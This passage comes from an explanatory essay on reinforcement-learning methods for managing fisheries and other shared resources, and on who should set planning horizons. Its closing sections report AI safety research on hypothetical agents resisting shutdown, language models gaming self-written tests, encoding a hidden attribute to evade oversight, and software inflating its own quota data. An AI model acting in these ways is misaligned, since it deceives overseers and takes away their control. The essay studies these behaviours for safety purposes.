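and the multiplier λ changes after each round:

new λ = old λ + α · (measured cost − d),

with zero as its lowest value. The number α sets the size of the adjustment. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the price of breaking the limit. It rises while the software exceeds the limit and falls when there is room to spare.

In the example fishery, the cost is the shortfall from 40,000 tonnes, with a surplus counting as a negative cost, and d is zero. The multiplier λ then works like the bonus b. The table compares adjusting λ by 0.005 and by 0.015 for every 1,000 tonnes of shortfall, assuming the software finds the best plan for each λ before changing it.

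| Round | λ with small steps | Stock left (tonnes) | λ with large steps | Stock left (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25,000 | 0 | 25,000 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 36,250 | 0.225 | 58,750 |
| 3 | 0.094 | about 39,060 | 0 | 25,000 |
| 4 | 0.098 | about 39,770 | 0.225 | 58,750 |

With small steps, λ approaches 0.10. If the growth parameter later falls to 0.3 and training continues, λ rises to about 0.117 and the stock stays near 40,000 tonnes without anyone recalculating the bonus. With large steps, the software alternates indefinitely between conserving too little and too much. *CSPO* (2026) similarly reports that in methods that add a squared penalty, the multiplier can grow too fast and oscillate unless developers tune it for each task.

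Real software learns its behaviour and the multiplier together, and may break the limit often. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a system with a multiplier and a budget of 1% broke the hard limits of a simulated pendulum 7.95% of the time in its best version and 43% in its final one, though the final figure varied greatly between training runs. On a simulated drone, the figures were 35% and 59%. Another system, which overrode any action it predicted would break a limit, had no violations by construction. These are balancing tasks with good measurements, whereas a fishery override would depend on the yearly stock estimate.

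A system that respects its limit only on average can still do damage. If the floor is 40,000 tonnes, a stock that alternates between 20,000 and 60,000 tonnes meets it on average but repeatedly falls to half that level. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the stricter condition that h(x) ≤ 0 at every time step, where x is the state and h(x), in this example, is 40,000 minus the remaining stock. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such limits are much harder to learn, and that many developers enforce them with a separate mechanism that corrects unsafe actions.

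### Limiting the chance of collapse

When bad years occur at random, a fishery manager can't guarantee that the stock will never collapse, but can limit the probability. To do this, the manager gives the software a variable that equals 1 if the stock collapses and 0 otherwise, and sets a limit on its expected value, which is the probability of collapse.

The usual formula discounts costs as well as rewards, so it can permit a collapse that comes late enough. At a discount rate of 20%, a collapse in year 17 counts as only 0.045 of an immediate one. A plan that is certain to destroy the stock in that year would therefore satisfy a 5% limit. To prevent this, the developer can leave the cost undiscounted and state how many years the limit covers.

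The period a risk limit covers matters as much as its percentage. A 1% chance of collapse every year adds up to a 39% chance over 50 years. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a system to stay safe with probability 1 − δ for T steps. A limit of this kind does not apply after step T, just as ICCAT's 15% limit for bluefin tuna ends at year 30 of the simulation.

Two plans can also have the same chance of falling below the floor but differ in how far they fall. A limit on the average outcome in the worst 5% of cases, a measure called *conditional value at risk*, would distinguish a plan that leaves 35,000 tonnes in those cases from one that leaves none. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that such limits often need specialised algorithms.

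### Which limits can last?

A manager may want to keep both the fish stock and the catch above a minimum. *Viability theory*, which Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, is used to find the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which a manager can stay within all the limits forever. Eisenack and colleagues apply the theory to a fishery with both minimums, where the minimum catch is what the fleet needs to cover its fixed costs, keep people employed or supply food.

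Suppose the example fleet must land at least 8,000 tonnes a year and leave at least 20,000 in the water. If a season opens with 30,000 tonnes, the fleet can meet both limits, because a catch of 8,000 leaves 22,000. But the next season then opens with about 28,900 tonnes and the third with about 27,500. In the third season, a catch of 8,000 would leave only about 19,500, so the fleet can no longer meet both limits.

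To find the kernel, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from all the states that satisfy the limits now, K₀, and remove those that will fail later:

Kₖ₊₁ = Kₖ ∩ Pre(Kₖ).

Pre(Kₖ) contains the states from which at least one action leads into Kₖ, and ∩ means a state must belong to both sets. In the example, K₀ requires an opening stock of at least 28,000 tonnes. This minimum rises to about 29,300 tonnes when looking one season further ahead, 30,400 for two seasons and 34,300 for ten. With more seasons, it approaches 35,639 tonnes, the stock at which the fish left after a catch of 8,000 tonnes grow by 8,000.

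Below 35,639 tonnes, no plan can meet both limits, so the manager has to either accept a smaller catch for a while or permanently lower the minimum. If the minimum catch is above 10,000 tonnes, the kernel is empty, and the manager learns before the season starts that the limits contradict each other. In a model of a lake shared with farmers, *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) likewise finds states from which even the most severe controls cannot prevent failure.

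*Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) applied this analysis to an anchovy fishery that had collapsed. It required at least 7 million tonnes of anchovy in the sea and a catch of 2 million, with separate minimums for a predator. The calculation showed that, in theory, managers could have met these minimums during the collapse. That conclusion depends on a simple two-species model, and managers would not have known its numbers in advance.

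Wang and Zhang's software learns the kernel from recorded data, without a growth model. In each round, a recorded step counts as a success if it breaks no limit and ends in a state kept in the previous round. Because the targets are only yes or no, they don't shrink as the horizon gets longer, as discounted safety scores can. The method met the average limit on all 17 simulated robot and driving tasks and had the lowest average cost of the methods compared.

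But the data must include good decisions. If a fleet always overfished when the stock was at 40,000 tonnes, its records would contain no example of a safe way to continue from there. The method could then wrongly exclude that state, and later rounds would not restore it. The proof that the method finds safe states also assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same result, which is not true of a fishery.

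Viability theory identifies the plans that respect the limits but doesn't choose among them. The manager can maximise income among those plans or accept any that is good enough. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* recommends the second approach, which it calls satisficing.

### Keeping objectives separate

A weighted sum requires someone to choose the weights before seeing the plans they produce. The alternative is to calculate a range of plans first and then choose one. A plan belongs to the *Pareto front* if no other plan does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

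If the objectives in the example fishery are the long-run catch and the stock, the Pareto front begins at a stock of 50,000 tonnes, which allows a catch of 10,000 tonnes a year. Leaving 60,000 tonnes reduces the yearly catch by 400 tonnes, going on to 70,000 reduces it by another 1,200, and going on to 80,000 by another 2,000. The floor of 40,000 tonnes is not on this front, because a stock of 60,000 allows the same yearly catch of 9,600 tonnes and leaves more fish. Only the extra catch taken while the stock is being fished down to 40,000 could justify that floor.

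*Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual weighted sum of objectives, in which the weights add up to 1. This sum can miss good compromises. Suppose a dam can operate in three ways, each scored out of ten for power and for farming.

| Plan | Power | Farming | Best possible result with weights | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | Wins if power has more weight | 3.2 |
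| B | 4.5 | 4.5 | Never wins | 4.2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | Wins if farming has more weight | 3.2 |

Plan B always scores 4.5, while the better of A and C scores at least 5. Taking the square root of each score first makes B the best plan, because the first few points then count for more than the last few. The developer must apply this *concave utility* to each year separately. Otherwise, alternating between A and C looks better than B because both sides average 5, even though one side gets nothing in any given year.

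Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, tested several methods on a model of the Nile. Each month over 20 simulated years, the software sets how much water to release from four dams in Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt. It keeps four objectives separate: generating hydropower in Ethiopia, reducing Sudan's irrigation shortfall, reducing Egypt's irrigation shortfall, and keeping the water at the High Aswan Dam high enough to generate power.

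The benchmark was EMODPS, a specialised search method for water management. The researchers compared the sets of plans by *hypervolume*, which is larger when a set includes better plans or covers more trade-offs. The best of three reinforcement-learning methods reached 68% of the benchmark's hypervolume, and the second-best reached 10%. The text also lists 10 to 11% for the third method, but the hypervolumes in the results work out to about 1%. On average, EMODPS found 327 different plans, while the learning methods found 9 to 51.

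Part of the gap may come from unequal training. Each learning method had 200,000 monthly steps, while EMODPS had 20,000 evaluations. If one evaluation covers all 240 months, EMODPS trained on 24 times as many simulated months. The researchers say they based these amounts on when each method stopped improving, so more training might not have helped much. Either way, a water agency would currently do better with EMODPS, the specialised method.

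Conventional software can also miss part of a front. *A Multiobjective Water Allocation Model for Economic Efficiency and Environmental Sustainability* (2026) weighs farm income against environmental harm in dry, average and wet years. One standard solver largely failed to produce a representative front, and another found only part of it. Running the model many times from random starting points improved the coverage. If a compromise is missing from the results, the solver may have failed to find it.

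Having many plans is also useful after one is chosen. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preferences are hard to predict and can change over time. An agency that already has the front can switch plans after a drought without training new software. Even with the front, the three countries would have to negotiate how much Egyptian irrigation is worth in Ethiopian electricity.

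### Keeping options open

All the methods so far require a list of what to protect. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, tried to avoid this by rewarding software for keeping future tasks possible. Their basic version adds the following to the normal reward:

β · D · Σ F(i) · γ^N(i).

Here F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, N(i) is the number of steps needed to complete it from the current state, and γ is the discount factor. The sum covers all possible tasks. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, and β sets how much future tasks count.

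Suppose the only future task is to open a season with about 60,000 tonnes of fish, and γ is 0.95 a year. With 50,000 tonnes left in the water, the task takes one year and is worth 0.95. With 10,000 left it takes seven years and is worth 0.70, and with 1,000 it takes fourteen and is worth 0.49. With none left it is worth nothing. Catching the last 1,000 tonnes therefore removes about half of the task's original value, whereas under a fixed bonus per tonne they would count the same as any other 1,000.

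Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward in small grid puzzles where the shortest route breaks a vase or pushes boxes into corners. An older method, which rewards the ability to return to the starting state, protected the vase but not the boxes. The box puzzles required an irreversible step, and after it the software could no longer earn that reward, so it had no incentive to avoid further damage. The future-task reward prevented all the damage in puzzles where the computer could calculate the reward exactly. In the largest puzzle, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and a neural network approximation still caused about one side effect per game, compared with three for software without the extra reward.

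The basic reward created a new problem in a simulated sushi restaurant. The software took a dish off a conveyor belt just before it reached a customer, because the customer would eat it and make any future task with that dish impossible. A fishery agent with this reward could similarly try to keep other fleets away, because their catches reduce what it can do later. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes the reward as based on the agent's own ability to complete future tasks, so a coastal village's lost options would not count.

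The remedy is to compare the result with a *baseline*, which is what would have happened if the software had followed a default course such as doing nothing. The software then incurs no penalty for options that would have disappeared anyway. With this change, the exact version left the sushi alone.

Choosing a baseline for a fishery is difficult, and Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice to others. If the baseline is no fishing, every catch may count as damage. If it is last year's overfishing, the software can continue overfishing without penalty. The researchers recommend comparing the outcome with what would have happened since the start. If the comparison instead restarts each year from the current stock, a depleted fishery becomes the baseline and the software has no incentive to rebuild it.

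Too much weight on options would also prevent fishing. A fleet can reduce a full stock to any lower level in one season, but rebuilding it takes years, so a full stock usually leaves the most options open. Krakovna and colleagues used the highest weight (β) that still let the software finish its task. Managing a fishery is an ongoing task with no finish, so the developer would have to decide how much catch to give up.

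### Short plans and a margin for error

A developer can also rely on short plans that the software renews often. *Graph-Based Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Benders Decomposition* (2025) applied this method to irrigation scheduling for the 2024 growing season. The software kept soil moisture within its target zone and used the same total amount of water with or without a learned agent, but it used the water 5% more effectively with the agent. Short plans suit irrigation because soil moisture responds quickly to it. For resources that respond more slowly, a short plan also needs an end value or a floor.

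The safety margin should depend on how uncertain the measurements are. Suppose a survey puts the opening stock at 60,000 tonnes, with a standard error of 6,000, and the floor is 40,000. A manager who treats the estimate as exact can take 20,000 tonnes. But there is about a 5% chance that the stock is below 50,100, so a manager who wants to be 95% sure of keeping the floor can take only 10,100. If a better forecasting system halves the error, the safe catch rises to about 15,100.

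A fixed, low catch requires much less information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a simulation of a smaller fishery with the same growth parameter as the example, 0.4. An agent that ignored the future took 50% more than the maximum sustainable yield and emptied the stock in about fifteen steps. A constant catch of half the maximum did not cause a collapse. In the example fishery, that would be 5,000 tonnes a year, which the stock can sustain from any level above about 14,600 tonnes left in the water, but the fishery would forgo half of its maximum sustainable catch.

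Uncertainty can be a reason to take more. In some of the earlier models To reviews, the threat of collapse makes heavier fishing the best choice. If the example stock has a 10% chance of disappearing each year whatever anyone does, an owner who discounts at 5% should leave about 29,200 tonnes instead of 43,750, because fish left in the water may be lost. The case for restraint is stronger if a larger stock makes collapse less likely.

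### The judgement that remains

A critic could object that all these methods only move the value judgement to a different number. The example fishery supports this objection, since a floor of 40,000 tonnes, a bonus of 0.10 for an owner who discounts at 20%, and a discount rate of 8% with no bonus all lead to the same stock. Eisenack and colleagues accept the point for viability limits, which they say cannot be based on facts alone because the limits express what people want or find acceptable.

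The objection is correct, but the choice of method still matters. Fishers and officials find it easier to argue about 40,000 tonnes in the sea or a 5% chance of collapse in 50 years than about a multiplier of 0.10. The methods also fail in different ways, and simulation tests like those used for tuna catch rules can reveal some of these failures before anyone fishes.

| Method | Information needed | Typical failure | What people still have to choose |
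|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for remaining stock | Growth, prices and discount rate | Protects less when these change | Size of the bonus |
| Floor | Current stock and any tipping point | Rests on a wrong estimate or blocks an urgent catch | Level and exceptions |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | Many simulated or recorded seasons | Meets the limit only on average, or oscillates | What counts as a cost, and the limit |
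| Limit on the chance of collapse | How often bad years occur | Ignores what happens after the period ends | Acceptable chance and period |
| Viability kernel | Effects of every possible action | Is empty, or wrong because the model is | Minimum stock and minimum catch |
| Pareto front | A model and a measure for each objective | The search misses good compromises | One plan from the front |
| Reward for keeping options | Future tasks and a baseline | Interferes with others or prevents use | Tasks, baseline and weight |
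| Short plans with a margin | Frequent measurements and their error | Misses slow damage or gives up too much catch | Size of the margin |

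## Who should set the horizon, and do people follow the advice?

An AI system can calculate a sustainable allocation, but the stock will still run down if its users ignore the advice. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind trained software to divide a common pool among people who could then do as they liked with their shares.

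### A field of flowers

In their online game, four players depend on a field that holds at most 200 flowers. Each round, a manager divides flowers among the players, who decide how many to give back and keep the rest as money. The returned flowers grow by 40% before the next round, but a field that falls to zero never recovers. Most games last 40 rounds, which the players don't know.

If each player gets 50 flowers and returns about 36, the field grows back to 200 and everyone can keep about 14 flowers a round indefinitely. A screenshot in the 2024 preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* shows a round in which the players returned 14, 0, 0 and 28 flowers. The field shrank from 200 flowers to 58.8.

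Whether a player gains by returning a flower depends on how the manager divides the flowers. Under equal shares, a returned flower becomes 1.4 flowers, but the player who returned it gets only a quarter of that, or 0.35. The manager can instead give each player a share proportional to what they returned in the last round. A player who returns one flower then gets all 1.4 back, as long as the field is below its limit. However, a player who returns nothing receives nothing in the next round, so they have nothing to return and can never receive flowers again.

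The researchers wanted software to find a better rule, which takes far more games than people can play. They recorded 537 games between people and trained neural networks to imitate the players. They then used reinforcement learning to train a manager on these simulated players. Its objective was to maximize the total that all four players kept over 40 rounds, with no discounting and no credit for flowers left at the end.

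Koster and colleagues then tested the software on 640 new people, with 40 groups of four under each manager. In the table, inequality is a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all four players keep the same total and 0.75 if one of them keeps everything.

| Manager | Someone still playing after 40 rounds | All four still playing | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% of games | 5% | about 0.1 |
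| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional shares | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned manager | 65% | probably 55% | just over 0.2 |

Inequality was low under the first two managers mainly because everyone earned little. Players under the learned manager kept about 150% more in total than those under proportional shares, the best of the other three managers. The paper's wording makes the 55% a share of the surviving games, which would be only 36% of all games. But it may be a share of all 40 games, since that gives exactly 22, while 55% of the 26 surviving games is not a whole number.

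### What the software learned

The learned manager was generous to everyone when the field was full and strict when it was low. When players kept too much, it typically gave them nothing for one to five rounds, then drew them back into the game with a larger offer. When the researchers told it that the field was 90% smaller than it really was, it behaved much like the proportional manager.

In simulated games of up to 1,000 rounds, the pool lasted 271 rounds on average under the learned manager, compared with 105 under proportional shares and 32 under equal shares. The length varied widely, and no human group played that long. Still, the result suggests that software trained on a 40-round objective will not necessarily run the pool down at round 40. The manager was not given the round number, although its memory could have let it count rounds.

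Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple formula that imitates the software. When the field holds *R* flowers, the formula divides a fraction (*R*/200)^22 of them equally among the players and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned.

| Flowers in the field | Fraction divided equally | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | about 15 |
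| 180 | 10% | about 4 |
| 150 | 0.2% | less than 0.1 |

A player who keeps everything therefore gets almost nothing until the others have rebuilt the field. The researchers found that readmitting players earlier did not work well, because the offers were too small for them to participate properly again.

With human players, the formula produced about as much money as the learned manager and shared it more equally. A second learned manager, trained on data from more games, earned somewhat more than the formula but again divided the money less equally. The players clearly preferred the formula. They rated it fairer and easier to understand, and would rather have played with it again. But the researchers had told them how the formula worked and had described only the aim of the learned manager. The players may therefore have preferred the formula partly because it was explained to them, and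 a developer could try to explain learned software too.

In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row. Their earnings rose from the first game to the third under the second learned manager but fell under proportional shares. The instructions said that the field would last if everyone kept 29% of each offer, but knowing this was not enough to make the groups under proportional shares stick to that amount. The instructions also said that a single player might earn more by taking more, which may have encouraged some players to do so.

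All the players were in the UK or the US and played for small sums. Nobody could take more than the manager offered, so it was closer to a regulator with perfectly enforced quotas than to an AI recommender.

### Unequal neighbours

Everyone in the flower game shares one pool, whereas farmers on an irrigation network may share different canals with different neighbours. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulated such a network. Each individual has a pool that it shares with its direct neighbours, and also belongs to each neighbour's pool. An individual can contribute only if it has at least one unit for every pool it belongs to, so someone with 2 neighbours needs 3 units and someone with 50 needs 51.

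Equal sharing reduced cooperation to almost nothing. Proportional sharing kept it at about half, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. On networks where a few individuals have many connections, a learned planner raised cooperation to nearly 100% and lowered the Gini coefficient to about 0.3.

Oin and colleagues also turned the planner's behaviour into simpler rules. On networks where everyone has a similar number of neighbours, the rule for sharing depends on how much the pool holds, as in the flower game. Where the numbers differ greatly, the rule depends on each individual's position. It protects those with few neighbours from running out, rewards those in the middle for contributing, and keeps those with the most neighbours from accumulating resources.

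The study had no human participants, and its simulated individuals changed their behaviour by a fixed formula based on their own and their neighbours' earnings. The model also strongly favours full cooperation, because a pool's maximum yield falls to a quarter when half its contributors stop. Each pool distributes everything in every round, so the study tests whether simulated individuals keep contributing, not whether they would leave a stock alone to regrow.

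### Advice that people can ignore

A recommendation that users can reject is more like a preset option than an enforced limit. *From self-interest to collective action* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2025) tested presets in a shared-resource experiment. Compared with a control group that had no preset, people took more when the preset was high and less when it was low. Both effects were temporary, and the low preset's effect wore off sooner. Their size also depended on people's own inclinations. If AI advice works the same way, a cautious recommendation may restrain users for a while, but it can't replace an enforced limit.

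Organisations also override advice, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. Brazil's grid operator corrected forecasts that were too optimistic, while Canada's ministers rejected advice on cod that was better than their own decision. Neither case involved a language model, but they show why the share of advice people follow is a poor measure of success.

Suppose an adviser is right in 80 of 100 seasons, and a manager overrides it in 20 seasons chosen at random. On average, 16 of those overrides reject good advice and 4 reject bad advice. If all mistakes are equally harmful, overriding improves the results only when more than half the overrides reject bad advice. An experiment on reliance therefore has to include wrong recommendations and record whether people can spot them. It should also run long enough to show the later damage from overfishing, because a manager who hears only about this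 season's landings may learn to distrust good advice to fish less.

### Four possible choosers

A company that operates a fishery knows its costs and customers, but it may not operate the fishery for long. If its licence ends in five years and it gets nothing for the fish it leaves, an adviser that adopts the company's horizon will assign no value to those fish and may recommend catching nearly all of them in the last season. The government could change the advice without changing the software, for example by paying the company for the fish it leaves.

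A regulator can consider all the fleets together and enforce a limit, although its members may serve short terms. The people who depend on the resource often have the most to lose. *Collective action and cooperation among users of common-pool resources* notes that communities have prevented overuse by developing their own institutions. Such groups can still leave out people who live downstream or hope to start fishing later.

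If none of these groups decides, the developer does, even if only by choosing a technical setting such as the discount factor. A factor of 0.99 per weekly step equals a yearly discount rate of 69%. Koster and colleagues likewise chose the 40 rounds and the objective of total earnings themselves, which is reasonable in an experiment.

*Designing Human Centered AI Mechanisms* (2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used players' votes to define success. It examines whether reinforcement learning could design a way of sharing money that people measurably prefer. It also acknowledges that people hold many different views, so it is unclear whose preferences the software should follow. Voting is a natural way to settle how four players share today's money, but it is less suitable for choosing a horizon because only people who are present can vote.

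Future people can't take part in any of these decisions, so somebody alive now has to put whatever weight they deserve into the rules. The flower game doesn't test how well players would treat future people, because players who hold back benefit from it a few minutes later. If a new group took over the field after round 20, the first group would have no financial reason to leave the new group anything.

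In one practical arrangement, a public body consults the users and sets a minimum stock and how long it must be maintained. The operator then chooses a discount rate for decisions above that minimum. The developer makes the discount rate, the end value and the length of the plan visible as settings and explains how they affect the catch. This lets people see who made each choice, though it doesn't guarantee that the choices are good.

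### One number or a menu?

An AI recommender can give a single figure, or it can show several options with their later consequences. Suppose the example fishery opens the season with 60,000 tonnes. The menu below compares larger catches with the sustainable catch of 10,000 tonnes. After this season, the fleet stops fishing until it can again leave 50,000 tonnes in the water, then returns to the sustainable catch.

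| Catch this season (tonnes) | Extra catch now | Closed seasons afterwards | Catch given up over the next nine seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 1 | about 10,400 |
| 35,000 | 25,000 | 2 | about 29,000 |
| 50,000 | 40,000 | 6 | about 60,100 |
| 60,000 | 50,000 | All | 90,000, and 10,000 a year after that |

A village whose crops have failed might sensibly choose the third row, gaining 25,000 tonnes of fish now and giving up 29,000 later. A single recommendation would hide either that option, if it were 10,000 tonnes, or the later loss, if it were 35,000. The menu also makes disagreement more useful, because people can debate whether the trade is worth making without having to argue about a discount rate.

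But a menu also has a horizon. If the fourth row covered only the next four seasons, the catch given up would be 40,000 tonnes, equal to the extra catch now. If it covered only two, the catch given up would be 20,000 tonnes, and the larger catch now would look worthwhile. A menu should therefore also show the stock remaining at the end of the period it covers. The presets experiment suggests that the choice of which row to highlight would also affect what people choose, at least at first.

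A menu doesn't suit every decision. A battery's owner can't choose from a table every five, minutes, so they have to approve a rule in advance. Even for a yearly catch, if the list is long, whoever writes the summary may end up making the real decision.

### When the order is to maximise this quarter

Suppose a fleet manager tells a language model to maximise landings this quarter and doesn't mention later quarters. The model can comply without comment, refuse, recommend a smaller catch without saying so, or give the requested plan and explain the harm it would do later. Recommending a smaller catch without saying so is the hardest to defend, because the manager would think the smaller figure was the maximum.

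Guidance from two large developers points towards the last option. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells them to point out briefly when a request may conflict with the user's long-term goals and then to respect the user's decision. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks them to volunteer information the user would want and to respect the user's right to make decisions within their own purview. But a fish stock shared by ten fleets is not obviously within the purview of one fleet's manager, and neither rule settles how far a model should go on behalf of the other nine fleets.

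An AI assistant has the most reason to speak up when the harm is large, hard to reverse and easy to overlook. One sentence is enough, such as "This catch would close the fishery for six seasons." The manager can read it in a few seconds and ignore it if they already knew. If the assistant says nothing, a manager who didn't know about the harm could end up with a plan they might never have approved.

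There are also good reasons not to warn about sustainability. The manager may have already weighed the later losses, or a regulator may have set a total catch that protects the stock. The model may have little information about the local fish, in which case a confident warning would be a guess. If every answer includes a remark about sustainability, people will soon stop reading the remarks, including important ones. Some users will also resent a distant company's views on how a poor village should feed itself.

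It seems reasonable for the model to mention the downside once, in numbers if it has them, and only when this is likely to change the decision. The model should then carry out the decision if it is lawful and within the agreed limits. But an AI agent that sets catches itself should stop and ask before it takes the stock below the minimum, because there may be nobody to read a warning. The pressure tests also showed that a warning does not guarantee a sound plan.

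### The safety argument against long horizons

Most of the remedies for overuse would have software look further ahead, but some safety researchers think that very capable AI should not do this. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues focus on agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do. If such an agent aims to maximise its reward, and people may at some point withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove people's control over it. They argue that capable long-term planners in general have the same incentive, however developers build them.

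The argument applies even to an agent that manages a fishery without greed. Suppose its objective is to maximize the total sustainable catch over fifty years, and a new government plans to switch it off in year ten and bring back heavy fishing. The agent would score higher if it prevented the shutdown. An agent that counts only this season's results would gain nothing from preventing a shutdown next year.

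Testing may not reveal the danger. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the research centre where Cohen worked, explains that testers may have to give a system a chance to escape human control to find out whether it would. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

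According to LawZero's profile *Michael Cohen*, the paper's first author found that advanced long-term planners would probably interfere with what they observe and compete with people for resources. This finding depends on several assumptions. Much of his research looks for designs that avoid them, and the profile reports some success.

It also applies poorly to most of the software that now manages resources. Brazil's planning program looks years ahead, but it only calculates the value of water from a fixed model and has no way to act against the people who run it. *Position* (2025) suggests instead regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they carry out on their own. By that standard, a program that plans fifty years ahead but only gives a committee one number could need less supervision than an agent that buys, sells and sends messages on its own for a week.

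### Short-sighted training, far-sighted approval

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that language-model agents that choose whatever looks best at each step make early commitments they can't undo. The paper proves that choosing this way can lead to results arbitrarily far from the best possible, and that looking even one step ahead avoids some traps that defeat every strategy of this kind.

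A method from Google DeepMind tries to keep the foresight while removing the incentive to plot. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent on one step at a time with

reward = immediate result + approval.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer gives it without waiting to see the result. The agent can still act with the distant future in mind, but it learns to do so only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

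MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent uses one action to set up a later one that earns a high score in a way its designers would not want. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write very simple tests that its programs could easily pass. With MONA, it scored lower during training, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

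In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without naming the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them from the summary alone. Ordinary training taught it to encode the nationality in the summary's tone, but MONA did not. The encoding returned under MONA when the overseer's approval depended on what a frozen copy of the decision-maker did with the summary. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a plan looks good rather than simply reward whatever works.

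### Could this protect a fish stock?

In principle it could, because far-sighted approval plays the same role as the end value of a finite plan. Suppose fishing costs nothing and the overseer of the example fishery discounts at 5%. If the approval equals the end value calculated earlier for that rate, the best one-season decision is again to leave 43,750 tonnes in the water. The overseer doesn't have to be exactly right. If the overseer estimates the fastest growth rate at 0.3 instead of 0.4, the agent would leave about 41,700 tonnes, which lowers the yearly catch by only about 1%.

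The overseer who gives the approval effectively sets the horizon, and the method does not make that person patient. An overseer who discounts at 20% would approve a stock of 25,000 tonnes. The method also depends heavily on the overseer's understanding of the resource, since the software can't account for a slow-acting danger that the overseer doesn't recognise.

MONA also does not prevent harm that an agent can do in a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too small to have an unacceptable effect. Setting the catch once a year is too large a step, because one season is long enough to empty the example fishery. Weekly decisions would be safer, but each would need its own approval. Even with weekly decisions, a fixed minimum stock would still be worth having.

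The main drawback is the loss of good strategies that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. An overseer might also have rejected the learned rule for trophy walleye, which closes a lake for years and then fishes it hard. Scientists who had studied that rule could have explained it to the overseer, but only because less restricted training had already found it.

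Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. For a fishery, the better reason to consider it is that software may influence the data used to set its own quota. Suppose the software chooses where boats fish, and next year's quota depends on this year's catch rates. Sending every boat to the densest schools won't increase this year's catch, which the current quota already limits, but it will make the stock look larger and raise next year's quota. Ordinary training over several years would reward the software for this, while one-year training would do so only if the overseer also mistook high catch rates for a healthy stock, as the scientists who advised on Newfoundland cod once did.
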